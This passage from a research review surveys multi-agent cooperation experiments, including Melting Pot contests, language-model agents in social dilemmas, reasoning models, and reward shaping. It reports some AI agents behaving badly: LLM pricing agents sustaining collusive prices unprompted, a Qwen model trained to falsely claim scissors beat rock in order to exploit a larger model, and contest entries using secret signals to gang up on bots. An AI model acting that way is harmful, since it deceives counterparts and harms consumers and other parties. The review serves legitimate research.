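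One of the games is a Prisoner's Dilemma for eight players, who walk around a map collecting "cooperate" and "defect" tokens. When one player fires a beam at another, the two play a round, and the tokens each carries determine its move. For example, a player with three cooperate tokens and one defect token cooperates with a weight of three quarters. In one scenario, one focal agent joins seven bots that cooperate unconditionally. Leibo and colleagues state that a rational focal agent should exploit them. In another, the seven bots cooperate until other players have defected against them twice, then defect against everybody for the rest of the game.

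Melting Pot also includes the seven-player game Cleanup. In one scenario, six focal agents share the map with a bot that cleans only while at least one other player is cleaning. In another, four focal agents share it with three bots that never clean.

### Selfish and prosocial agents among strangers

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, training a selfish version of each and a prosocial version with shared rewards. The table gives the average reward per focal agent for one of the algorithms, V-MPO. Scores in the two games are on different scales.

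| Game and partners | Selfish | Prosocial | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, with training partners | 7.3 | 18.6 | 0.9 |
| Visiting seven unconditional cooperators | 21.3 | 6.0 | 1.9 |
| Visiting seven bots that retaliate after two defections | 33.3 | 10.1 | 5.0 |
| Joined by two defectors | 7.0 | 6.2 | 0.5 |
| Cleanup, with training partners | 0.0 | 188.6 | 0.1 |
| Visiting four bots that mostly clean | 280.5 | 354.5 | 69.1 |
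| Joined by one bot that cleans if another player does | 65.8 | 250.5 | 29.0 |
| Joined by three bots that never clean | 0.0 | 28.4 | 0.0 |
| Copies of a single agent | 0.9 | 13.5 | 0.0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, prosocial agents did far better than selfish agents when each type played with its own kind, but worse in all three scenarios with strangers. Prosocial agents also scored lower on average across the whole suite. Leibo and colleagues give two reasons. Prosocial agents practised only with other cooperators, so they never learned to protect themselves from defectors. Sharing rewards also makes credit assignment harder, and can produce "lazy" agents that do little because they receive a share of what the others earn.

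Exploitation explains why the prosocial agents' score fell from 18.6 to 6.2 when two defectors joined them, but not why they scored 6.0 with unconditional cooperators, who don't defect. Shared rewards may be responsible for that score too. An agent that receives the same reward whoever wins a point has no reason to learn to win points itself, and the test counts only the points it wins.

Cleanup gave the opposite result. The selfish agents never learned to clean, so they earned nothing among themselves and did well only when bots cleaned for them. The prosocial agents did better in every scenario, although three free-riders cut their score from 188.6 to 28.4.

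*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets et al., 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios, added games in which players have different roles, and trained each kind of agent three times per game instead of once. Prosocial agents again scored lower overall, but this time they did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt games, as well as in Cleanup and two versions of Harvest. The agents and the scenarios had both changed, so it isn't clear which change reversed the result for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Either way, training for collective reward was a disadvantage on average across the games, but not in every game.

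Agapiou and colleagues also warn against relying on the suite's normalised scores, which place each agent on a scale that usually runs from random play to an agent trained on the test scenario. In Coins, random play scored so low that every trained agent appeared successful, though none had learned to cooperate. In one set of cooking scenarios, the random agent got the best score because it stayed out of the way of competent bots.

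### Overfitting to training partners

A machine-learning system overfits when it learns patterns in its training data that don't hold elsewhere. For an agent trained by self-play, the other agents are part of its training data. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes how agents that train together adapt to one another. Their training doesn't reward them for being able to play with agents they didn't train with.

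Suppose two agents each choose one of k equally good options, and they score 1 point if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Agents trained together settle on one option and then always score 1. If separate training runs settle on options at random, two agents from different runs will match only 1/k of the time. Pairing agents from different runs is called cross-play, and *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes it as the usual test of whether agents can coordinate with strangers.

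Melting Pot has a game much like this one, with three kinds of resource. Agents trained with an algorithm called A3C scored 4.4 among themselves. When one of them visited a group of bots that all preferred the same resource, it scored 2.7, 1.1 or 1.6, depending on the resource. Agents trained directly on those three scenarios scored 3.7, 3.2 and 3.2, so a visitor could have done much better by following the local convention.

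Greed can't be the cause here, because all the players want to match. It can't be the cause in cooking games either, where a team prepares meals for a shared reward. *PopGen* (2026) reports that agents trained by self-play earned nothing with their worst unfamiliar partners in some kitchens. So trained agents that do badly with strangers in a social dilemma may be willing to cooperate but unable to coordinate.

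Agents can also overfit because their training leaves out situations they will meet later. An agent trained among cooperators, for example, never practises responding to defection. Agents can also come to depend on a fixed division of labour. In Cleanup, prosocial agents averaged 188.6 when seven different agents played together, but 13.5 when copies of one agent filled all seven places. The original group had presumably split into cleaners and harvesters, and a group made up entirely of either does badly.

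The obvious remedy is to train with more varied partners, which a later section discusses. In *PopGen*, larger and more diverse groups of training partners raised agents' scores with the worst strangers. But Kang, Lee and colleagues argue in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) that varied partners often aren't enough for reliable cooperation with new ones. Agents also don't always overfit without varied partners. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) found that independent learners worked with new teammates about as well as agents trained with rotating partners. How badly agents overfit may depend on how many conventions a game allows.

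### The 2023 contest

Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, report on a competition that drew more than 600 participants. They used four games:

- The eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma described above.
- Cleanup, with seven players.
- Allelopathic Harvest, in which 16 players plant and eat berries. Berries ripen fastest if everyone plants the same colour, but players prefer different colours.
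- Territory: Rooms, in which nine players claim walls for reward and can attack their neighbours or destroy the walls.

Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios, and the organisers ranked them on 51 others. Scores were relative to published results for Melting Pot 2.0, with 1 matching the best baseline. Eight of the 23 teams in the final scored above 1.

Most teams started from independent reinforcement learners. The successful teams improved these learners, for example by adding rewards for useful behaviour or combining learning with imitation. One team trained its agents on the sum of their rewards, but the agents behaved badly in two of the games when they had no competitors, so the team added competitors to the training.

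The winning entry used hand-written rules instead of learning. Its designers wrote a separate set for each game and refined it by watching how it performed. In Territory: Rooms, their agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots. They treated neighbours that performed the same sequence as teammates and all others as outsiders to attack. In Cleanup, the agents lined up along a wall, and after 35 steps the two nearest the water became cleaners. Each cleaner stopped once it had seen enough other players in the water. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents preferred one kind of token and approached the nearest available player, whatever that player had done before.

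Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the bots with low rewards, and that the effect was strongest among teams with hand-written rules. In one recorded game, two focal agents killed the only bot and then shared its territory. The two top teams did very well in some games and very badly in others. The organisers concluded that they should have ranked teams game by game and used several measures of social welfare.

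### What a hand-written winner implies

A hand-written strategy can cooperate well, as tit-for-tat did when it won Axelrod's tournaments against strategies it had never met. So the contest may still have measured cooperation, even though the winning entry followed hand-written rules. But a team could win without an agent that had learned to deal with strangers. The designers used their own understanding of the games to work out what to do, and their agents would be useless in a fifth game.

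The hidden scenarios may also have been more familiar than the organisers intended. They came from the same broad classes as the public ones, and Trivedi and colleagues suspect that the two sets were too similar. Teams also received scores on 12 of the 51 hidden scenarios during a ten-day practice phase and could adjust their entries afterwards. People could anticipate much of what their agents would meet because the four games were fixed and the kinds of bot were predictable. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that trained agents might have had the advantage if the rules had been harder to understand.

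The secret signal in Territory: Rooms also exposes a flaw in the scoring. Because only the focal agents' rewards count, a team gains by recognising its own members and cooperating with them at everyone else's expense. The organisers had assumed that learning agents wouldn't exploit the distinction between focal agents and bots, but they hadn't allowed for people writing rules that exploit it.

### Which abilities did the top entries have?

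In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the contest to test whether cooperative abilities explained the scores. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the demands it made, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven demands that made scenarios harder. For each entry, they estimated an ability to meet each demand, plus a "base chance" of success where a demand was absent. An entry's expected score in a scenario is the product of seven numbers, one for each demand. Each number is the entry's ability if the scenario makes that demand and the base chance if it doesn't.

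Suppose an entry has a base chance of 0.95 and a reciprocity ability of 0.5. In a scenario with none of the demands, its expected score is 0.95⁷, or about 0.70. If the scenario demands reciprocity, the score falls to 0.95⁶ × 0.5, or about 0.37. An entry can therefore raise its average by improving at reciprocity or by doing better in scenarios that don't require it.

The top entries had clearly higher base chances than the others, but their cooperative abilities were not consistently higher. Some lower-ranked entries were better at reciprocity, following conventions and dealing with prosocial newcomers. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leaders, including several entries that had learned their behaviour as well as the hand-written winner, gained much of their advantage in situations where cooperation brought no extra reward.

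The ability estimates are rough because some demands appeared in only a few scenarios. For several entries, the model predicted scores too poorly for the researchers to use its profiles. The model also ignored which game each scenario came from, so an entry that excelled at Territory: Rooms could get a high base chance if scenarios in that game had fewer labels. The analysis is good evidence that the ranking didn't track cooperative ability, but weaker evidence about what any one team's agents could do.

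### A contest for language-model agents

A successor contest in 2024 replaced grid worlds with conversation. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe its results. Concordia is a simulator in which agents state what they want to do in ordinary English, and a language model acting as "game master" decides what happens. The contest used five settings:

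| Setting | What the players do |
|---|---|
| Reality Show | Talk, then play Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt |
| Pub Coordination | Agree on a pub despite different preferences and unexpected closures |
| Haggling | Bargain over the price of fruit |
| Labor Collective Action | Decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep working for pay |
| State Formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages against raiders |

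All 25 teams had to use the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and supplied only the surrounding code for organising the agent's memory and choosing what to ask the model. As in Melting Pot, the agents then met unfamiliar characters as residents or visitors. Smith and colleagues tried to design most scenarios so that an agent would do well only by finding gains for both sides, leaving less room to win by exploitation. They also included some uncooperative characters to see whether agents adapted.

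The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score in each scenario, to 1, the highest. Only five did significantly better than a simple baseline called the "rational agent". Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the abilities it seemed to require. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios labelled as requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion, while the worst were particularly weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. That weakness matters in social dilemmas because cooperation among strangers is hard to sustain if nobody objects to free-riding.

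In the final round, the five best entries and the baseline played one another, and the results showed how much an entry's ranking can depend on the other players. The entry that had come first against the organisers' characters dropped to last on Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess, though three other ranking methods placed it fourth. The overall winner had been fourth before the final.

Several participants said that their agents scored much higher during development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting to the practice scenarios may explain some of the low scores. Gemma 2 also sometimes strayed from its goals or produced irrelevant text. It was a small model even in 2024, so the scores are poor evidence of what current language models can do. The design is still more useful than the scores because it gave every team the same model and fixed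 the labels in advance.

### What does a high score prove?

A high score in Melting Pot shows that an agent can earn reward among unfamiliar players, but whether it did so by cooperating depends on the scenario. When the reciprocating bot joined the Cleanup players, somebody had to clean, and the prosocial V-MPO agents outscored even selfish agents trained on that scenario (250.5 versus 160.3). Among unconditional cooperators, exploitation was the better strategy, and selfish agents trained on that scenario scored 55.7 while the prosocial agents scored 6.0. Averaging the two scenarios therefore combines a score that cooperation raises with one that it lowers.

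The contest's organisers defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals "in ways that also promote social welfare". But they ranked teams only by focal reward, and their public scenarios included the visit to unconditional cooperators.

Scenarios with retaliation don't remove the problem. Leibo and colleagues point out that every game against the retaliating bots lasts 1,000 steps. The best strategy is therefore probably to cooperate until near the end and then defect. An agent with a perfect score would behave much like the deviators in Diplomacy that kept their agreements until it was safe to break them.

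The bots' rewards provide some of the missing evidence. In the 2021 tests, bots earned more on average when they played with prosocial agents than with selfish ones, although the prosocial agents themselves scored lower. This measure isn't enough on its own either, because it favours agents that let everyone exploit them.

A better test would compare how one agent treats different partners. Cooperating with reciprocators and resisting defectors both increase an agent's reward, so it could learn to do either purely out of self-interest. But it earns less reward if it doesn't exploit partners who can't retaliate. If an agent has shown that it knows how to exploit such partners and still doesn't, skill at earning reward can't explain its restraint.

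## Are language-model agents cooperative to begin with, and does further training change that?

Language-model agents could plausibly show that kind of restraint, because they don't start with random moves. Developers first train a language model to predict a vast amount of human writing, which contains promises, grudges, ideas of fairness and probably much of the research on the Prisoner's Dilemma. They then train it to be a helpful assistant. The model can therefore describe tit-for-tat before it has played any games, so it may avoid the early stage in which simple learners give each other no reason to cooperate.

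Many language models reciprocate without further training, but how much they cooperate varies greatly with the model, the game and the wording of the instructions. Models trained to maximize their own rewards in social dilemmas learned to defect.

### Repeated games

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play one another and simple fixed strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 behaved much like grim trigger, always defecting after a single defection by its co-player. It did worse in the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. A fair solution is to take turns, but GPT-4 failed to match a co-player that alternated. Its play changed when the researchers told it more about the other player or asked it to predict the other's move before choosing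 its own.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 newer models from seven developers. In the ten games that the paper classed as cooperation games, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the share of cooperative moves ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

This comparison exaggerates the difference because the two models had different partners. GPT-5 Nano was one of 16 mostly cheaper models that played one another and fixed strategies, while Opus 4.6 was one of nine leading models that played only fixed strategies. Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, by Affonso's counts, and GPT-5 Nano's in only 31%. GPT-5 Nano's own defections partly explain the lower figure, since a partner that reciprocates stops cooperating with a defector.

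The degree of reciprocity gives a fairer comparison, because it separates a model's responses from how often its partners cooperated:

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Degree of reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | 0.28 |
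| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −0.08 |

Thirteen of the 25 models had a degree of reciprocity above one half. In Wolfe and Plotkin's donation game, that level made cooperation worthwhile for a partner, and only one in eight random strategies reached it. The comparison is rough because Affonso's games were different, but it suggests that a population of language models would start much closer to stable cooperation than agents with random initial strategies.

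Newer models are not consistently more or less cooperative than older ones. Among models that faced the same set of partners, OpenAI's Mini models cooperated less with each generation (50.3%, 38.5%, then 6.3%), while Google's Flash models cooperated more (8.3%, 28.5%, then 56.8%). Affonso suggests that the difference comes from how each developer trains its assistants, but this is an inference from the pattern, since the experiment did not vary the training.

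### Shared resources

In GovSim, a simulation introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), five copies of a language model share a resource that they can exhaust. They decide how much to harvest and can talk to one another. Only the largest models ever harvested sustainably, and even the best kept the resource going in fewer than 54% of games. Communication was essential to their success.

The agents may have failed because they did not foresee the effects of overharvesting. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a sentence that researchers added to the prompt to address this. It tells each agent how much everyone can take before the resource begins to shrink. An agent that harvests sustainably only with this help was willing to cooperate but had not worked out how, like the grid-world agents that could not meet at a moving stag.

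Those scores are for models from 2024. The newer models in Guo and colleagues' 2026 experiments also exhausted the apples in Harvest, although they had to discover the rules themselves.

### Do models that reason at length cooperate less?

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Two studies from 2025 concluded that this makes models more selfish.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from four developers in single-round games, with 100 trials each. Affonso's data include three similar pairs, which mostly played repeated games. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices:

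| Models | Game | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Single-round Prisoner's Dilemma | 95% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | Single-round Prisoner's Dilemma | 96% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | Single-round Prisoner's Dilemma | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | Single-round Prisoner's Dilemma | 100% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking off and on | Affonso's cooperation games | 39.8% | 39.3% |
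| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off and on | Affonso's cooperation games | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | Affonso's cooperation games | 31.0% | 36.6% |

The two large drops both come from single-round games, where defecting is the correct choice for a selfish player. When researchers turned on thinking in the same model, cooperation barely changed.

Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason in steps before choosing. In a single-round public-goods game, its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33% when it used 15 steps. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". Cooperation may have fallen because the steps introduced a selfish goal, which reasoning doesn't have to include.

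Li and Shirado's repeated public-goods game is better evidence of harm, because the reasoning models' choices lowered their own earnings. Over ten rounds, groups of four o1 agents earned 740 points on average, while groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by contributing less, and GPT-4o then reduced its own contributions. However, Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, not that the game would repeat, so o1 may have treated each round as if it could be the last.

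Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play a public-goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. It also chose between two groups, one of which let members pay to reward or punish each other. Each group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among its members, so if all seven agents were in one group, each got back about 0.23 tokens for every token it contributed.

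The four non-reasoning models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 5.4 for o1-mini and 9.2 for o1-preview. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models often fail to sustain cooperation. But in their results, o3-mini, a reasoning model with three effort levels, contributed more as effort increased, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high-effort figure comes from a single run in which the agents swung between cooperating and defecting, so it is weak evidence that more reasoning helps. Still, the o3-mini results make it harder to attribute the o1 models' low contributions to reasoning itself.

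A newer experiment, *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), found no general decline in cooperation from earlier models to newer reasoning models. Models played a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma against scripted partners. Generous partners always returned cooperation and often forgave defection. Extortionate partners exploited the model by cooperating just often enough to encourage it to keep cooperating. Claude 3.5 cooperated in 56.8% of rounds and its successor Claude 4.6, a reasoning model, in 56.7%. GPT-4o cooperated in 42.9%, and the reasoning model GPT-5.2 in 54.4%.

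The three reasoning models in the experiment, which included Gemini 3, cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. In a "harmony game", where cooperating earns more whatever the partner does, they always cooperated, whereas the older models did so only about 60% of the time. GPT-4o's explanation for one defection, for example, was that both players had defected in the previous round. This suggests that the older models often followed a familiar pattern instead of working out the payoffs.

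De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the generations differ in ways other than reasoning, such as size and training data. They also asked the newer models to explain every decision, but did not ask the older ones to do so in the main runs. Even so, most of the evidence is consistent with the idea that reasoning makes models follow incentives more closely, so that they defect more in a single round and reciprocate when a repeated game rewards it.

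*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) further supports this account. Six recent models were instructed to pursue selfish goals, and all of them, reasoning models or not, defected throughout in four single-round dilemmas. When the researchers changed the rules so that cooperation could benefit the models, for instance by repeating the game, the models cooperated more and mostly justified their decisions by self-interest. The o1 models' low contributions in repeated games fit this account less well.

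### High prices that nobody asked for

Language models can also keep prices high without being told to. *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which GPT-4 agents set prices in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learners. The instructions told each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention coordination. Prices rose above the competitive level within a few dozen periods, whereas Q-learners needed hundreds of thousands. Small changes in the prompt's wording affected how far prices rose.

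In the October 2026 study itself, Jun Yeong Lee extended the market to four sellers and mixed models from different developers. Lee used each developer's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible. There were 20 runs of 200 periods for each combination of sellers. The collusion index runs from 0 at the competitive profit to 1 at the monopoly profit:

| Sellers | Average collusion index | Runs in which prices settled |
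|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 0.92 | 20 of 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 5 of 20 |

In 14 of the 20 runs, the GPT sellers' prices drifted far above the monopoly price of 2.05 and the sellers lost customers, so GPT's negative score doesn't mean that they competed. Their notes contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to the other sellers' prices. The model was GPT-5 Nano, which almost never cooperated in Affonso's games.

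Claude and Gemini kept prices high with little retaliation. In every run, each Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and each Claude seller at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices then fell together for about 30 periods and barely changed afterward. From then on, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers cut their price in the next period only 22% of the time and Claude sellers 18%. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, though, prices stayed at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit.

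Such sellers are easy to exploit. If three sellers charge the monopoly price, the fourth can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by charging 1.50. In the mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini, and GPT. Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned less than the two models that priced slightly below it. Frick's pricing agents that charged high prices whatever their rivals did had the same weakness.

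Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with one kind of model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The individual mixtures differed more, but none of those differences remained significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons.

Similarity between partners may matter more in other games. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) paired 23 models in every possible combination and found that they cooperated more when their internal representations were alike. One of its games was a five-round public-goods game in which each dollar contributed returned 65 cents to each of the two players. Tewolde and colleagues found that the cooperation their models achieved through repeated play fell drastically when co-players changed from round to round. Language models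 therefore still have difficulty extending cooperation to new partners, even though they start with human knowledge.

### Memory, wording and agreeableness

A model might cooperate because it recognises a famous game. Affonso replaced the names of the moves with random letters, but the standard version's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are also well known. The harmony game is a better check, because a model that relies on a remembered answer for the Prisoner's Dilemma should choose the wrong move there. Models could also recognise the pricing market. Lee's agents never saw the demand formula, but Claude's and Gemini's notes mentioned collusion in more than a fifth of periods.

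The game and the prompt can greatly change how much a model cooperates. LLaMA 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, more than any other model and slightly more than people in a similar earlier study. In Affonso's games, it cooperated only 19.9% of the time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no explicit goal, while Tewolde and colleagues told theirs to be selfish. A cooperation rate therefore describes a model under particular instructions. Affonso planned to test other cover stories and goals but did not do so on a large scale.

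Training a model to please its users could make it agreeable towards everyone, including co-players that exploit it. The public-goods experiment provides some evidence of this. People gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, but every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished. Yet agreeableness can't explain the behaviour of the strongest reciprocators in Affonso's games, which defected after more than 90% of their partners' defections.

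### Training on self-interested reward

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues tested whether cooperation survives further training. They took existing models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and trained each against itself by reinforcement learning, rewarding each agent only for its own payoff. They used three repeated games:

- A Prisoner's Dilemma that did not use the game's name and labelled the moves A and B.
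- Split No-Comm, in which two agents ask for shares of hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 to an agent, and both agents know all the values. If both ask for everything, they split every item equally, even when one agent values it ten times as much.
- Trust-and-Split, in which the agents divide coins. Each holds a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and coins are worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The agents exchange messages before making their proposals.

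Every model ended up greedy in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all of them initially earned more than the payoff for mutual defection, then gradually fell to that level. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy agents before their performance collapsed, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and became greedy without first doing better. The Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore the clearest case of training removing initial cooperation.

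In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told each other the truth about their hands and then both demanded all the coins. They earned 27.5 points a round, compared with 49.9 for agents trained on the sum of both payoffs. Their honesty did little to reduce their earnings, since each demanded everything anyway.

Language-model agents that start out cooperative can learn to exploit others when lying is profitable. Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that they set to low reasoning effort and did not train. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B. For example, when it held scissors against rock, it would falsely claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more of the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 Nano had a similar result. GPT-5 Nano tends to defect in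 matrix games, but that evidently didn't protect it in a game with conversation.

These experiments trained two agents together with identical settings. Wolfe and Plotkin's results suggest that a large population with varied learning rates might behave differently. Piche and colleagues tried one source of variety by having a Qwen model play against older versions of itself as well as the current one. With this change alone, every run still ended in greedy play.

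Their remedy was Advantage Alignment, a learning-aware method that a later section explains. With it, the Qwen model earned 2.96 points a round in the Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 1.0 without it. It cooperated with copies of itself and defected against defectors. The researchers also froze agents trained this way in Trust-and-Split and trained new selfish agents against them. The new agents learned to cooperate because that was the most profitable response.

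The remedy is not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs still produced greedy agents, and when Piche and colleagues tried the method on another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs ended in malformed text. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

### Disposition or default?

The last round of a game is a good test of whether a model is disposed to cooperate, because the co-player can no longer retaliate. Affonso's prompts stated the number of rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds, about as often as in the round before, while Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate dropped from 54.1% to zero. In de Melo and colleagues' study, when partners were generous, Claude 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated in the last round with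 these partners if they had a good reputation, so even its last-round behaviour depended on the setting.

The Claude models gave up points they could have taken safely, which the game's rewards can't explain. Affonso suggests that they may value cooperation for its own sake, or may just not reason backwards from the end of the game. Neither experiment trained these models on their own payoffs, so the results don't show how easily such training would change the behaviour.

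The open models that Piche and colleagues trained cooperated at first, but training on reward could remove that tendency. The same may not be true of every model, especially a larger one whose developer has trained it to cooperate. But a selfish reward gives an agent no reason to keep a habit that lowers its score, however it acquired the habit. Reciprocity is more likely to last because it can earn back the points the agent gives up, provided that the co-player responds to it. Many language models learn to cooperate from human writing, which spares them the difficulty of discovering cooperation, but they still face the difficulty of keeping it if developers then train them on selfish rewards.

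## Can changing the reward produce lasting cooperation?

If agents learn to defect under selfish rewards, developers can train them on different rewards. This often produces cooperation, but usually because the new rewards remove the dilemma. The cooperation may then fail when those rewards end or the agents meet a selfish partner.

### Counting the co-player's payoff

The simplest change is a prosocial reward, which mixes an agent's own payoff with its co-player's. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, use a weighted sum:

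training reward = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × co-player's payoff

A selfish agent has w = 0, and an agent that counts both payoffs equally has w = 1/2. With the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, the agent's training rewards are:

| Agent's move | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 4w |
| Defect | 4 − 4w | 1 |

Cooperating is the better reply to a cooperator when 3 > 4 − 4w, and the better reply to a defector when 4w > 1. Both conditions reduce to w > 1/4. Above that weight, neither greed nor fear gives the agent a reason to defect, so it no longer faces a dilemma.

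The designer's choice of w changes the prosocial agent's training reward but not the game's payoffs, so a selfish co-player can still earn 4 points a round by defecting while the prosocial agent gets 0. More training doesn't help, because with w = 1/2 the agent's training reward is 2 when it cooperates with a defector and only 1 when it defects in return.

A weight below one quarter leaves a milder dilemma. With w = 0.1, the four training rewards are R = 3, S = 0.4, T = 3.6 and P = 1. By Wolfe and Plotkin's test, a selfish learner gains from cooperating only if its co-player's degree of reciprocity exceeds one third, but for this agent the threshold is 0.23. About 30% of random strategies meet the lower threshold, compared with 22% for the higher one. The agent would still defect against a defector, so a small weight could make reciprocity easier to find without making the agent easy to exploit.

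Larger groups may need much larger weights. Willis and colleagues define a game's self-interest level as the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep, passing the rest to the others, while everyone still prefers to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, it is three quarters. In a public-goods game that multiplies contributions by m and shares them among n players, it is m/n. If m is 1.6, four players can each keep 40% of their reward, but 16 players can each keep only 10%. However, *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) finds that in some games the difficulty need not grow with the size of the group, if the players can choose suitable recipients for their transfers.

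Peysakhovich and Lerer add that when an agent has little influence on others' payoffs, counting those payoffs adds noise, which makes credit assignment harder and slows learning. As in Guo and colleagues' Cleanup experiments, keeping some self-interest can help. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022), six agents played Cleanup. When the weight on each agent's own reward rose from 0 to 0.2, four agents picked apples instead of two, and the group's reward increased by 33%.

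### A stronger case in the Stag Hunt

Prosocial rewards promote cooperation more in agents that fear an unreliable partner than in agents tempted by greed. With Stag Hunt payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 1, a selfish agent should hunt the stag if it thinks the probability that its partner will too is above one half. For a prosocial agent that gives weight w to its partner's reward and 1 − w to its own, the threshold is (1 − 3w)/2, which is 0.2 when w is 0.2 and zero when w is one third.

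Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that making even one of two agents prosocial enlarges the basin of attraction of joint hunting. The prosocial agent can itself earn more because its partner learns to hunt too. In their matrix-game experiments, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two.

The effect was less reliable in larger groups. When five agents formed a star-shaped network, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that all of them would hunt. When every agent was connected to every other, a single prosocial agent had little influence. In another game, where the lowest effort among five players determined the group's success, agents coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial. A single prosocial agent also made little difference in a grid-world Stag Hunt, where agents exploring at random seldom reached the stag together.

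### Guilt and envy

An agent can also care about how its reward compares with other agents' rewards. Hughes and colleagues adapted a model of inequity aversion from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In a group of N players, agent i's training reward is

uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where each sum runs over the other players j. The α term is a penalty for earning less than others, which Hughes and colleagues liken to envy. The β term is a penalty for earning more, which they liken to guilt.

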